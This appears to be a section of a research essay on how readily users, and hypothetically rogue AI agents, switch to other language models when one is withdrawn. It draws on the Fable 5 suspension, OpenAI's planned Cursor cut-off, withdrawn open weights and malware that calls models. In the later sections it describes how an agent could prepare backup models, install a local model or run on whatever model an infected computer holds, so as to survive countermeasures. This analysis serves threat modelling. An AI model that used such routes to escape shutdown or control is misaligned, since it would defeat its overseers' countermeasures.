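### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to the dates in a notice that Willison (2026)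 reproduces.

The New Stack's article on the ban (2026) describes how companies that had automated work with Fable 5 lost access to it within an afternoon. The article also lists open models that were ready to replace it. North Mini Code had come out three days before the order, Kimi K2.7-Code came out the same day, and GLM-5.2 followed the next day. Developers had not built any of these models in response to the ban.

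*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) has some usage data for this case. It collected June traffic figures for OpenRouter, a service that lets people switch freely between more than 400 models.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic, in trillions of tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
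| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the figures support a weaker claim. The weekly shares appear to count only GLM-5.2 and omit the older GLM-5.1, which was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of traffic in the first week. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from between 1 and 2% to about 7%.

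Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, while GLM's grew by about 1.9 trillion. Even if all of Anthropic's lost traffic went to GLM, it would explain only a sixth of GLM's growth. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, it lost about a trillion tokens a week, which could explain about half of GLM's growth.

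The timing doesn't suggest a sudden move to GLM either. In the three days after the suspension, GLM-5.1's traffic was below its usual level, although two of those days were a weekend. It jumped to 231 billion tokens on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter, and to 345 billion the next day. By 19 June it was back to 67 billion, and GLM-5.2 was handling most of the traffic. The traffic figures don't show whether people switched by hand or their software chose a GLM model automatically.

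Price is another explanation for GLM's growth. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that GLM and Kimi cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi to save money. Chinese models had also overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February, months before the suspension. Use of Chinese models more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June, but the suspension, the low prices and the new releases all contributed, and their effects can't be separated.

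Many people who had tried Fable 5 probably went back to Anthropic's older models. Anthropic's traffic was about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. One developer wrote on DEV Community that he had moved his agents back to Opus 4.8 by changing one model name in a settings file. The switch was easy partly because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so people had built little that depended on it. It was possible only because the order affected two particular models. If Anthropic had closed the developer's account, he would have lost Opus 4.8 too.

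Switching to another company's model could be almost as quick. Two coding scaffolds, Cline and Kilo Code, supported GLM-5.2 on the day of its release. Some developers finished projects over a weekend and noticed no difference, while others complained that the model's reasoning went in circles and wandered off the task. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected developers to send only some of their work to GLM-5.2.

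In one arrangement, software could pass a request to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers counted towards its score, but much lower when testers counted each refusal as a failure. The backup model therefore recovered much of the score lost to refusals. However, Anthropic made both models and had chosen the backup in advance.

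### Cursor and the cut-off that never came

Cursor is a scaffold for writing software, and its users can choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service (OpenAI, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

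OpenAI never carried out the plan. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. So there is no usage data from after a cut-off, but the plans for one show how much would have depended on OpenAI.

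OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, according to Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had a reason to play down the loss, but users already had alternatives. Claude was available in Cursor, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Grok 4.5 had been available on every Cursor plan since July. By Truell's figure, most of the traffic would not have needed to move, much as an agent would not need to respond to a countermeasure against a model it doesn't use.

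Users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models would have had more trouble. They could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts to Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) says this would have worked for chat and for agents on their own computers, but not for automatic code completion, agents running on Cursor's servers, or the command-line tool. Even when a scaffold supports many models, some of its functions may depend on one company's contract with another.

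OpenAI also gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, while users of Fable 5 got none. Defenders acting against rogue agents would presumably give no warning, so the suspension of Fable 5 is the better comparison for speed. But Anthropic told customers it hoped to restore access as soon as possible, and some may have waited. A permanent withdrawal might have made more people switch.

### Weights that stay in circulation

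Withdrawing an open-weight model is harder because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Gordon (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that people who run a model on their own computers can sidestep attempts by developers and governments to control access.

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released the WizardLM-2 language models and removed them about a day later because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its Hugging Face account without explaining why. In both cases other people uploaded copies, which the models' licences allowed. Software that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its old address failed until someone changed the address, but anyone who had already saved the files could keep using them.

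These copies did not add variety to the public pool. They would help a lineage only if it downloads its weights again for each new copy of itself and can find the new address.

A model's size may also affect whether copies survive a withdrawal. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only a few gigabytes, small enough for many people to keep a spare copy. GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so probably far fewer people store the whole model. Its quantized versions are smaller and might survive more easily.

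A developer can still stop releasing new models. KrASIA points out that Chinese companies may not offer their models to outsiders indefinitely. If they stopped, both rogue agents and defenders like those at Hugging Face could keep using the existing models but would get no new ones from those companies.

### Malicious programs that use models

Some malicious programs already call language models while they run. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, which got its commands from a Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face. Because LameHug was built to use that model, it would have lost its source of commands if the host had blocked its requests, unless its operators supplied another.

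A program could avoid depending on a model host by using a model already present on the infected computer. In *Import AI 432*, Clark describes such a research prototype from the security company Dreadnode. It completed one narrow task on its developer's gaming computer. The approach is limited for now because most computers have neither a built-in model nor a processor powerful enough to run one.

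In principle, such a program could run on whatever model each computer had. A population of these programs would then use a variety of models without anyone planning it. The prototype is weak evidence for this, because it was tested with a single small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and its developer had to revise the instructions repeatedly until that model performed well. The same instructions might not work with a different model.

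Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it considered the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in early July 2026, and found a new version of the program later that month. The new version targeted trained AI models on company networks, which are expensive to replace. People may have made this change, and it would count as substitution only if the program had switched to another model after losing the one it ran on. It is not known whether any malicious program has yet done so without human help.

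### Who did the choosing

When Opus and Fable refused to read the attack log, Hugging Face's staff could still work out that safety filters were the obstacle and look for a model that would run without them. A rogue agent that has lost its model can't do this, because it needs the model to reason.

An agent could get around this by preparing beforehand. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude installed a Qwen model while Claude itself was still working. A scaffold could also have a backup model already set up, as with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and switching would then require no reasoning. But a backup helps only if it still works after the same countermeasure, and someone has to choose it before knowing what the countermeasure will be.

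The people in these cases could also tell whether the replacement worked. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack commands, and its staff could test GLM-5.2 by giving it part of the log. Developers who moved away from Fable 5 could check the code the new model wrote. A rogue agent that didn't know what had stopped the other copies would have no such way to test a replacement.

The human users also had money, lawful accounts and suitable computers, and nobody was trying to stop them from switching. Hugging Face could run a 744-billion-parameter model because it already had the hardware. A developer could return to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic was still willing to serve him. Under attack, a rogue agent with similar abilities would therefore probably switch more slowly than these users did.

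The evidence that alternatives were available is stronger. GLM-5.2 existed before Hugging Face needed it, and Cursor offered several alternatives before OpenAI threatened to leave. But people are more likely to write about a switch that worked than about one that failed. A company that lost Fable 5, found nothing good enough and abandoned its project would have barely shown up in OpenRouter's figures.
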